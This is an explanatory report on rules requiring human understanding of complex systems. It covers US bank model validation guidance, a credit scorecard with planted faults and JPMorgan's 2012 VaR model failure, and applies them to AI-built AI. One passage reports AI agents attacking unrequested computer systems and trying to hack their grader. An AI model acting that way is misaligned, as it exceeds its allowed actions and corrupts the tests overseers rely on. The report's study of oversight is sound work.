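# Understanding requirements in bank model risk management and safety-critical software certification, and their use for overseeing AI-built AI

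## What it means for a rule to require understanding

An understanding requirement is a rule that lets an organisation rely on a complex system only after named, qualified people have shown that they can explain, check or criticise how it works. Bank supervisors in the United States have applied such requirements to the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. Aviation authorities require something similar for the software that helps to fly an aircraft, and a nuclear regulator in Canada once delayed a new reactor over a similar requirement.

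These rules are relevant to AI because companies now use their own AI systems to write much of the code, and to do a growing share of the research, for the next generation of systems. If AI systems end up building their successors more or less alone, could regulators or states insist that humans still understand the result? Such demands have had mixed results in the past. Some reviewers held a system back until they could follow it, and others approved one they had not understood.

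### How much of AI is already AI-built

An AI-built AI is an AI system whose design, code, training data or training decisions came mostly from other AI systems. If code were all that counted, the leading laboratories' systems would already qualify. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Google said in April 2026 that AI wrote 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving what the AI wrote (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*).

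Research is further behind, though it is moving quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and takes part as a collaborator or more in over 90% of it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that the company measured. On the scale Anthropic used, which it borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, an AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level prompt and a human only supervises. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, staff records and messages yielded about 15,000 tasks, Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. AI therefore did much of the work behind one of the most detailed public measures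 of how far AI has taken over AI research.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has checked some of this independently. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and that estimates of the speed-up itself range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The speed-up estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Readers can't narrow this range themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top.

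The current Claude is, by these figures, an AI-built AI in its code but mostly not in its training decisions. Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains well behind them at choosing which goals to pursue. As far as anyone has said publicly, no system yet fully meets the definition. The trend towards such systems is clear enough to justify asking what humans should still have to know when they arrive.

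### Four things a person can understand about a system

"Understanding" can mean several different things, and much of the confusion about rules that require it comes from not distinguishing them. A passenger lift illustrates the differences.

- Its purpose and limits. The lift carries people between floors, takes eight of them, and is not for use in a fire. A notice on the wall is enough to convey this.
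- Its behaviour. Someone who has watched the lift for long enough, or tested it with weights, knows that it stops level with the floor, that the doors stay shut between floors, and that an overloaded car will not move.
- Its internal workings. An engineer can explain why a snapped rope does not send the car to the bottom of the shaft: a device called a governor senses that the car is going too fast and triggers brakes that grip the guide rails.
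- The process that produced it. The manufacturer knows who made the rope and from what steel, who installed the brakes, and which version of the control program went into the cabinet on the top floor.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Most passengers know the lift's purpose and roughly its behaviour, which is all they need. An engineer who knows the mechanism perfectly may not know that a supplier sent a batch of bad rope. Knowledge of the process matters most for properties that are hard to detect in the finished product, such as a flaw inside the steel, which a day of riding the lift will probably not reveal.

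The same four kinds of understanding apply to an AI system, but in different proportions. Developers can write down what a model is for and test its behaviour at length. Its internal workings are much harder to understand, because training a neural network produces an enormous collection of numbers that no person wrote, and researchers can explain only parts of what those numbers do. Until recently, developers understood the development process best. A human team had picked the data, written the training code and debated the settings, and somebody could usually explain why the team had made a given choice.

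Delegating work to AI reduces that knowledge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One person's remark about bad days is weak evidence, but the figures on human attention suggest the same problem. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. According to IT之家, the company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human. Even if those are the right 50, a person who reads them knows the development process through a small sample that software selected.

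Drug regulators approve medicines on the strength of trials, sometimes without anybody knowing how the medicine works, and patients are better off for it. This is a reasonable objection to requiring more than good evidence of behaviour from AI, but there are two answers to it. The first, which also applies to medicines, is that a trial only tells you about conditions like those of the trial. The second is that an AI system, unlike a medicine, can interfere with its own test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at his own company.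 When a system can interfere with its test, good results are weaker evidence, and overseers also need some knowledge of the system's internals or of the process used to develop it.

### Four questions to put to any such rule

A rule may require understanding from the people who built the system, a reviewer who had no part in building it, the operator who will use it, or the regulator. These people have different incentives as well as different knowledge. A builder usually knows the most and has the strongest reason to think well of the result.

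Rules differ in what they require people to understand. A rule that requires understanding only a technology's purpose and limits is easy to write and satisfy. A rule that requires understanding its internal workings may be impossible to satisfy for some technologies, and the regulator must then either ban the technology or accept a substitute for that understanding.

Many understanding requirements are weaker than they look because nobody can inspect comprehension directly. Authorities have to accept some outward sign of it, such as a written critique, an independent reconstruction of the design, or records linking every requirement to the code that implements it (engineers call this traceability). Someone can produce any of these without understanding the system.

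A requirement to understand a system is only advice if failing to meet it has no consequences. Possible consequences include limits on how the organisation may use the system, an order to fix it, and refusal of a licence.

In most countries, a trained inspector must know how a lift's safety gear works and how the car behaves under load. The inspector shows this knowledge by examining the gear and testing the car, and can have the lift taken out of service. Passengers need not understand anything. People generally accept this arrangement, which suggests that a useful rule will more often require understanding from a particular person with the power to say no, and rarely from humans in general.

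### Comprehension as a line that AI development should not cross

The argument for treating comprehension as a red line is roughly that every other safeguard on AI development, such as approval by a manager, testing before release or a promise to stop if something looks wrong, relies on someone being able to tell a sound system from an unsound one. People have had that ability partly because they built the systems. Once AI systems do the building, a flaw can pass from one generation to the next without anyone being in a position to notice. Anthropic describes one possible future in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models builds up over generations, becoming more common and "less understood", until people can no longer control the systems. On this view, humans should stop while they can still follow what is happening, because afterwards their approval would be little more than a formality.

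The actual proposals would require something different. The best known is the statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under it, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories counted creating new systems of similar or greater ability as a form of improvement, so the rule covers AI-built AI. But a person can approve a successor they cannot explain, and can assist by supplying the computers. Requiring assistance would keep humans in the process, and so preserve some knowledge of it in practice, without setting a standard for how much they must know.

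In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), an essay on AI and national security, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would deter each other from reckless bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, at first with cyberattacks and in the extreme by striking data centres. They expected rivals to want to stop, among other things, a project to hand AI research over entirely to AI. The trigger is danger to other states, and a rival that feared a project would not fear it less if the project's engineers understood it well.

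Of all the proposals, the one in Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 comes closest to requiring process understanding, because outside evaluators would examine training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. In September he warned that AI systems improving their successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and proposed that every leading company give these evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But the proposal requires only that outsiders be able to look, and Amodei did not say what would follow if they could not understand what they saw.

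*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI improving AI. *AI*, a newsletter summary of the plan (Parekh, 2026), describes the limit as a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The plan would also let the government or licensed testers block a release or an internal training run. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and exempted safety and security work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that models cannot yet build their successors "without human intervention and understanding" but may soon be able to.

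So the word appears in the description of the danger but not in the rule. The 14-day wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything about the new model, and no one has to demonstrate anything at the end of it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the wait is also far too short. He assumes six further generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, and at 14 days each the waits total twelve weeks. A longer wait would address his objection, but it still wouldn't require anyone to understand the model. A waiting period does give people time to study the model, and a rule that required understanding would need to allow that time too.

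People drafting red lines have understandably preferred to require approval or delay, since it can be checked whether someone signed a form or two weeks have passed. Understanding comes in degrees, and the obvious thresholds don't work. If the rule required full knowledge of a model's internal workings, developers broke it years ago with models that humans built. If it required only that some employee be able to give a plausible account of the system, every developer could meet it. Even thresholds that sound more measurable are hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It is harder still to determine whether rival states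 could verify each other's compliance with a rule that requires understanding.

Requiring human understanding may still be workable. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and human understanding is a natural candidate for what lifts it. The difficulty is turning understanding into a requirement that a reviewer can assess and a developer can fail. Specialists in bank model risk management and safety-critical software certification have worked on that problem for decades.

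Bank model validators review the quantitative methods a bank relies on, and work separately from the people who built those methods. Their job is "effective challenge", the 2011 US guidance's term for criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to get a model changed.

Software certifiers decide whether the programs in an aircraft, or in the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, are fit for use. Some work for the regulator, and in aviation others work for the manufacturer under powers the regulator has delegated. They seldom build the software, so they depend on the evidence its developers provide and on their own ability to find problems with it.

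## The 2011 US bank guidance and its demand for effective challenge

From April 2011 to April 2026, American supervisors judged how banks handled their models against a 21-page document, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Reserve then replaced it with a revised letter, SR 26-2.

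The OCC had asked for something similar since May 2000. Its earlier bulletin, *Risk Modeling* (2000), described several cases in which decision makers had seriously damaged their banks by relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into a model's results. In many more cases, only luck had prevented a large loss. The OCC wanted banks to have a model's logic reviewed independently and to compare its results with other models and with later events. It was also alert to deliberate abuse, since a modest change in assumed future interest-rate volatility can shrink a bank's estimated exposure or raise the value of its derivatives, and so hide a trading loss from senior managers who would not notice the change. The OCC therefore asked for independent review of changes to existing models as well as of new models.

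The 2011 guidance kept most of this and extended it from validation to the way banks build, use and govern models. The regulators cited only recent supervisory and industry experience as the reason for the change. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, gives a more specific reason. It says that before the 2008 crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how badly things would go wrong at the same time, and too few independent people challenged those models. That fits the timing, though the guidance never mentions the crisis.

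### Models and the two ways they do harm

The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They divided a model into input, processing and reporting components, and expected banks to validate all three. The definition covered methods whose inputs were pure expert judgement, as long as they produced numbers, but not a spreadsheet that adds up a column. In *Model Risk Management* (2021), its booklet for examiners, the OCC distinguished models from tools that apply fixed rules and give answers with no uncertainty. It added that some AI would meet the definition of a model, and that banks should manage any AI system according to the risk of its task, whether or not it met the definition.

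The guidance identifies two sources of model risk, error and misuse. Errors can enter at any stage from the choice of theory to the final code, or come from bad data. Even without errors, a model of mortgage defaults fitted to years of rising house prices might be useless once prices fall. Banks sometimes misuse a model knowingly, by applying it to a new product, and sometimes without noticing, because customers or markets have changed.

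These sources of risk call for different kinds of understanding. Catching an error requires someone who can examine how the model works. The person acting on the result doesn't need to understand the mathematics, but has to know what the model is for and where it stops being reliable to avoid misusing it.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning informed criticism that leads to changes in a model. Criticism that is correct but ignored does not qualify. The regulators said that effective challenge depends on three conditions and explained where each one comes from.

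Incentives come from separating critics from developers, and from pay and a corporate culture that reward criticism. Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. The regulators suggested linking validators' pay directly to the quality of their reviews. They did not value independence for its own sake, though. Developers could do some of the validation work, since they are often best placed to do it, provided that an independent person reviewed it critically and did further validation.

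Competence comes from technical knowledge, modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. A validator could learn from the developer, but not only from the developer. Competence is the only one of the three conditions that concerns understanding. The other two determine whether a person who understands the model has a reason to speak up and whether anybody has to listen.

Influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank, and support from senior management. Validators needed the power to take a problem to people senior to the developers. As evidence of influence, the regulators proposed a record of cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. A supervisor can check such a record without judging anyone's comprehension. However, a validation team can inflate its record with trivial changes, and a bank with good models may have few changes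 to show.

The regulators did not think a bank could leave criticism of a model to its daily users, even though those users know the business and want the model to work. The regulators agreed that users' complaints can be healthy when they force developers to justify their assumptions. But users tend to examine only the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay, and they are less likely to challenge an outcome that favours them. They may even conclude that model risk is low because the model's decisions have looked profitable. For example, a trader is likely to complain at once if a model undervalues his positions, but not if it overvalues them and he books a profit. If users report mainly the errors that hurt them, the errors left in a bank's models will tend to be ones that make results look better than they are.

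### How validation worked

Validation started before a bank used a model. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until they were fixed. If they could not be fixed within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. These limits on use made the guidance an understanding requirement. A bank could still use a model that it could not properly validate in advance, for example because it had too little data, if it recorded the gap, told users and senior management, and added other controls.

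The first element of validation was conceptual soundness, which validators could assess before the model made any live predictions. They read the developers' account of how they had built the model and compared the theory, main assumptions, data and specific calculations with the alternatives. They also checked that the data resembled the bank's own customers or markets. In sensitivity analysis, they changed an input slightly to see whether the output moved by a reasonable amount, then changed several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions. They also tried extreme values to find where the model broke down.

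Once a model was in use, the regulators expected banks to keep monitoring it. Staff were to check that the data were still accurate and complete and that only approved people could change the code. They were also to compare the model with a benchmark, such as an alternative model or data source. Agreement with the benchmark counted in the model's favour, but the regulators warned against relying on it too heavily. They also wanted banks to track overrides, where staff replaced a model's answer with their own judgement. If overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed rebuilding.

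The last element, outcomes analysis, compared a model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For example, banks can back-test value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank sets its daily estimate so that losses should exceed it on 1% of days, it should see two or three such losses in a year of 250 trading days. Ten would suggest that the model understates risk. The regulators also asked banks to check whether these losses cluster. Three in one week would be an acceptable number for the year, but the model may be reacting too slowly to a change in the market.

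Outcomes analysis requires the least understanding of the model, but its results often come late. Back-testing a model that forecasts many years ahead takes many years, and the regulators could offer only early-warning measures in the meantime. They also saw validation as an important check in good economic times, when estimates of risk become too optimistic and recent data contain little sign of stress. A bad model can have an excellent record in those conditions, so a validator has to look at how it works to find the flaw.

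### A credit scorecard with planted faults

Some of this work is mechanical, and some of it needs a critic. The difference is clear in a small artificial case from *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) built it to measure whether AI agents would add anything to validation. In this case, a scorecard estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default from one input, utilisation, the share of their available credit that they are already using. The bank approves anyone who scores 550 or more.

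The scorecard first puts the applicant into one of three bands, divided at 30% and 80% utilisation. Each band has a weight: the natural logarithm of the share of good borrowers who fall into that band divided by the share of bad borrowers who do. A negative weight therefore marks a band that is commoner among people who default. The rest is arithmetic:

- z = −2.0 − 0.8 × weight
- probability of default (PD) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
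- score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln[(1 − PD) / (50 × PD)]

The last formula gives 600 points to an applicant whose odds of repaying are 50 to 1, and 20 more points each time those odds double. In the specification, the top band has a weight of −0.4. In one version of the case, the deployed software has +0.7 instead. An applicant at 90% utilisation then fares as follows:

| | Specified weight | Deployed weight |
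|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| z | −2.0 + 0.32 = −1.68 | −2.0 − 0.56 = −2.56 |
| Probability of default | 15.7% | 7.2% |
| Odds of repaying | 5.4 to 1 | 12.9 to 1 |
| Score | 535.6, rounded to 536 | 561.0, rounded to 561 |
| Decision at a cutoff of 550 | Refuse | Approve |

One wrong number turns a refusal into an approval. Finding this error takes no knowledge of lending. An automatic test runs 40 inputs through both the deployed software and a separate implementation of the specification, and the comparison fails for ten of them. Someone who understands lending could have spotted the error by eye, because a weight of +0.7 implies that people close to their credit limit are about twice as common among good borrowers as among bad ones.

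Another version has a subtler coding error. The software puts an applicant at exactly 80% utilisation into the middle band, which raises the score by 11.5 points but leaves it below the cutoff. A test that compared only decisions would miss this, because both implementations produce a refusal. The automatic test finds the error by comparing the estimates.

In a third version, the code follows the specification, and the fault is in a note where the developer claims that calibration is acceptable, meaning that predicted defaults roughly match actual ones. In one segment of borrowers, however, the model expected 20 defaults and 45 occurred, 2.25 times as many. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move a count of 20 by about 4.5 in either direction (the square root of 20), so an excess of 25 is more than five times the usual variation. Defaults aren't fully independent, since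 one factory closure can cause many at once, and a validator would want to ask about that before blaming the model. If the error is even across the segment, an applicant with a stated default probability of 7% really has one of about 16%, which is above the roughly 10% that corresponds to the cutoff of 550.

None of the original automatic tests caught this fault. A critic had to doubt the note and think of looking at the segments separately. Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a calibration check for each segment to the automatic workflow, and that check caught it.

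Even then, a fourth fault went undetected. The developer's study of one input counted applicants by district but contained no evidence on how districts related to different groups of people, or on how using the input would affect who got selected. No automatic test in the case detects that omission, and a reviewer would notice it only by knowing what the study should have contained. These faults were planted in an invented model, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind is in real banks.

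### Records, restrictions and models bought from outside

A validator can only criticise choices that somebody wrote down. The regulators wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. In 2000 the OCC had written that the most rigorous banks documented a model fully enough for someone else to rebuild it exactly. It also recommended testing simple models by having two people build them independently and checking that the results agree precisely, since both are unlikely to make the same mistake. In 2011 the regulators acknowledged that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, and told banks to give them incentives to do so.

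Each bank also kept an inventory of its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Each entry was to cover the model's purpose, its inputs (which might be other models), any restrictions on its use, who was responsible for building and validating it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. Risk-control staff had authority to impose those restrictions. They could also let a model run temporarily without the usual validation, but only under controls such as a deadline for completing the validation.

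Many banks buy models from vendors who won't show them the code. The regulators allowed this, but said the vendor should explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results and state its limitations. The bank should rely more heavily on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, compare the model's results with its own experience, and build up as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the vendor went out of business. In effect, a bank could make up for knowing less about a model's internal workings by gathering more evidence of its behaviour, as long as somebody at the vendor could explain the design. The OCC had already said that widely sold models still need checking, rejecting the argument that they have "met the market test", and that banks with good validation procedures often found material processing errors in them.

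Bankers call this division of labour the three lines of defence. The developers are the first line, independent validators are the second, and internal auditors, who check the validators, are the third. The 2011 guidance refers to ownership, controls and compliance rather than lines of defence, and has internal audit assess the whole arrangement. Auditors were to check that validation happened on time, that the model inventory was complete, and that the validators had the skills, standing and incentives to report problems. They were not supposed to validate the models again.

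### Who had to understand what

The standard of understanding varied with the job:

| Who | What they had to understand | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The theory, mathematics and data, and the reasons for choosing them | Documented evidence for each choice |
| Validators | Enough of the design to criticise it, and the business that uses it | Validation reports, and changes made as a result |
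| Managers who act on the results | What the model is for and where it stops being reliable | Nothing specified |
| Internal auditors | Relevant modelling concepts and how the business uses them | Findings reported to the board |
| Board and senior management | Model risk, from single models and in total | Approval and yearly review of the bank's policies |

The guidance set its most demanding standard of understanding, outside the development team, for validators. They did not need complete knowledge of a model, but they had to understand it well enough to find its assumptions and limitations and to say whether the design was justified. Managers' understanding depended almost entirely on the quality of the reports they received. The OCC had given the reason in 2000, when it wrote that some models are too abstract for non-specialists to follow and that banks using them needed reports that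 turned the output into useful information "without disguising the model's inevitable limitations".

A bank could hire an outside firm to validate its models, but someone on its own staff still had to be able to understand and evaluate the firm's work.

Under the guidance, supervisors were to look at the bank's arrangements and at signs such as the clarity of the documentation, the problems reviewers had raised and what management had done about them. Supervisors did not have to understand or approve each model themselves, and nobody had to sit an examination.

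### Fifteen years of use

The regulators wrote "should" almost throughout the guidance, and the Federal Reserve maintained that its supervisory letters are not binding. But banks had good reason to treat the guidance as more than advice, because examiners used it in their examinations. The OCC's 2021 booklet reproduces passages from it and devotes about 50 pages to examination procedures and an internal controls questionnaire, more than twice the length of the guidance.

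At a senator's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the guidance. GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019) that the guidance was a rule under that Act because it substantially affected how banks ran their business. The Federal Reserve should therefore have sent it to both houses of Congress before it took effect, but had never done so. The finding gave banks no new duties, since GAO still described the guidance as non-binding. However, it allowed Congress to vote to overturn the guidance under the Act, as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) explained. The guidance remained in place for another six and a half years.

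Banks complained mostly about what they had to check and how much. In 2021 the American Bankers Association, commenting on software that looks for money laundering, said that the guidance worked well and should stay as it was. But it asked for examples showing how to tell a model from a simple set of rules, which changes to a model were material, and how often banks had to validate (ABA Banking Journal, 2021). Banks need to update this software quickly as criminals change their methods, and the OCC (2021) had already reminded them that April that the guidance was flexible enough to allow quick updates.

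Small banks had a similar problem. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the review could simply confirm that earlier validation was still adequate. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* notes that by 2025 the OCC had to clarify that community banks were not required to validate their models annually, presumably because some banks or their examiners believed they were. An understanding requirement can become box-ticking in this way, when the deadline gets more attention than the quality of the criticism.

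The Bank Policy Institute (2025), which represents large banks, made the broadest complaint. In a letter to the regulators, it reported that bank managers spent 42% of their time on regulatory and supervisory compliance in 2023, and objected to how much attention supervisors gave to immaterial issues. Its figures cover all regulation, so they don't show how much time model validation took. The institute called for the repeal of SR 11-7 in April 2025, but senior model risk executives at US banks disagreed, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. Those executives know the work best, but they also run the departments that the guidance made necessary, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

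GAO has supported detailed guidance. In a 2025 report on AI in finance, it criticised the credit union regulator's model risk guidance as too limited in scope and detail, and contrasted it with that of the other banking regulators (quoted by MeriTalk).

It is much harder to establish whether validation reduced banks' losses. The regulators gave no figures for this in 2000 or 2011. The OCC's remark about vendor models is evidence that validators find real errors, which is a necessary step, but it doesn't show how many of those errors would have cost money. The effect would be hard to measure directly because the losses a rejected bad model would have caused never appear in any accounts, and because the guidance applied to every bank these regulators supervised, leaving no obvious comparison group. Failures are easier to study. JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012 came the year after the guidance,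 and the bank's own reviewers had approved the risk model involved.

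## JPMorgan's 2012 losses and the risk model its reviewers approved

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders took positions so large that they moved market prices, and one trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale. The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and also drew on a report that JPMorgan's own task force published in January 2013. Several former London employees declined interviews, so most of what we know about the traders' motives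 comes from their emails.

### Who wanted a new model

JPMorgan calculated value at risk (VaR) over one day at 95% confidence, so an office with a VaR of $95 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

The investment office's limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. A trader who reaches a VaR limit is supposed to stop adding risk, so he benefits from a model that gives lower figures.

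Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the credit trading, asked for the new model in 2011. JPMorgan had told the investment office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The direct way is to sell risky positions. In an email that December, Martin-Artajo instead proposed to get $7 billion of a $13 billion reduction by changing risk models. He expected the VaR model to contribute only $0.5 billion.

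The bank gave the Senate subcommittee two other reasons for the change: new international capital rules and its belief that the old model overstated risk. Some evidence supported that belief. Losses should have exceeded the old model's figure on about 12 days a year, but the new model's developer said they hadn't done so once in the previous year. If the old model had been accurate and each day's result independent of the last, the chance of that would have been about three in a million. This was a good reason to examine the old model, but it didn't show that the new one was better.

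Patrick Hagan, the developer, had a doctorate in applied mathematics and had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, but he had never designed a VaR model. He reported to Martin-Artajo and said he felt rushed. In his write-up he called his method conservative and expected it to give higher figures than the old one, but it gave lower ones. Hagan told the subcommittee that he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

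On 16 January 2012, the investment office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. The office's chief risk officer told his superior that traders were offsetting some positions, but that "most importantly" the new model was close to approval and should cut the office's VaR by 44%. On 23 January Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, and John Hogan, its chief risk officer, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. The request they approved included the 44% forecast. Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers. That same day Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

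### What the reviewers let through

The model's reviewers worked in the Model Review Group, which belonged to the bank's risk division and did not answer to the traders. They found that staff had to calculate VaR by hand on spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone" and "not easily scalable". According to Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, they also found that the model gave rarely traded derivatives the same price from one day to the next. Because those prices didn't move, the portfolio looked less risky than it was.

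The reviewers asked for plans to fix the problems, with completion dates, but approved the model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to figures from 27 January onwards. Nobody set the dates, the investment office never completed the plans, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers checked whether the office had automated the calculation. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, concluded afterwards that the office should have met these requirements before using the model, and the 2011 guidance had already said much the same about significant deficiencies.

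They did even less to test the model's results. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. The task force found that this time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results at all, and that they did little back-testing because the investment office lacked the data. A comparison would have shown that the new model halved the office's VaR for 27 January, from $132 million to $66 million. When Senate subcommittee staff showed Hagan these figures a year later, he mouthed the word "wow". The subcommittee found no evidence that the reviewers questioned the fall.

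The task force partly blamed the bank's review policy. In a passage that Calleam quotes, it says the policy assumed that the investment office had robust systems like those in the bank's client-facing businesses. It adds that Hagan had asked for more support in developing the model but had not received enough.

### A change divided by the wrong number

Hagan also had to run the model. He told the subcommittee that he never got enough money for a database to supply it with trading data, so he entered data into several spreadsheets every trading day, often for hours.

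After the losses became public, the Model Review Group found further errors. The most significant was in the formula for how much a hazard rate, the rate of default implied by market prices, had moved since the day before. Hagan had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so every movement came out at half its true size. Some invented rates show the effect:

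| Old rate | New rate | Change | Divided by the average (intended) | Divided by the sum (actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 2.20% | +0.20 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 2.20% | 2.05% | −0.15 | −7.1% | −3.5% |
| 2.05% | 2.15% | +0.10 | +4.8% | +2.4% |
| Volatility (standard deviation of the three movements) | | | 8.5% | 4.3% |

VaR depends on how much prices and rates have moved in the past. If a model halves all those movements, a portfolio that gains and loses in proportion to them will appear to have half its true VaR.

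According to the task force extracts reproduced in *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), the formula error probably halved measured volatility, but nobody could establish how much it contributed to the halving of the office's VaR. The error may not have affected every instrument, changes in estimated correlations would have offset part of its effect, and its date is unknown. If someone introduced it after January, when the investment office was frequently changing formulas and code, even a perfect review would have missed it. Automating the calculation and controlling changes to it might have prevented the error, and the reviewers had at least asked for automation.

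The bank also missed a warning in April. A spreadsheet mistake left a loss of about $400 million out of the VaR for 10 April. Hagan, the office's risk managers and staff in another division noticed the mistake and corrected it promptly, but they regarded it as a one-off and did not look for other errors. Kwak argues that an error in the other direction would have been caught, because a doubled VaR would have stopped the traders and sent the analysts looking for the cause. This matches the regulators' 2011 warning about users who challenge only the results that hurt them.

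### What the lower figure allowed

JPMorgan considered lowering the investment office's limit from $95 million to $70 million to match the new model, but did not. Ina Drew, who ran the office, told the Senate subcommittee that "everything can't happen at once". The traders therefore had about $29 million of room under the limit, although they were already $37 million over it by the old model.

The net face value of the credit portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. By 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million, which was twice the office's limit. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May and restated the office's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It’s Time to Kill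 VaR* (2012).

### The $6.3 billion warning

Another measure showed the risk growing while there was still time to act. The comprehensive risk measure, introduced with the new capital rules, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets, at 99% confidence. For the credit portfolio, it was $1.97 billion on 4 January and $3.15 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then interrupted the calculation for five weeks. The next figure, for positions on 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

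Peter Weiland, the investment office's senior market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers "look like garbage". He later said he meant that they were unreliable. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk and development group, answered on 7 March that the model had not changed and that the $33 billion of positions the office had added since January fully explained the latest rise. He noted that Weiland and the office's support staff had confirmed the $33 billion. Martin-Artajo denied it the next day. Hagan wrote that trusting the model for such rare events was "madness", then proposed choosing which trades the measure would cover to minimise the bank's capital charge. A colleague advised him not to put such things in email.

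The estimate came so close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because the measure described a rare disaster and the investment office lost its money in fairly calm credit markets. Hagan also had a point, since any model has little data on one-in-a-thousand events. But the figure had more than tripled in seven weeks, and the bank's own specialist had given an explanation that anyone could check against the trading records. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the office could have avoided its very large trades in the second half of March if it had accepted the warning early that month. Venkatakrishnan eventually persuaded Drew that the model was accurate, but by then it was too late.

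### What the supervisors knew

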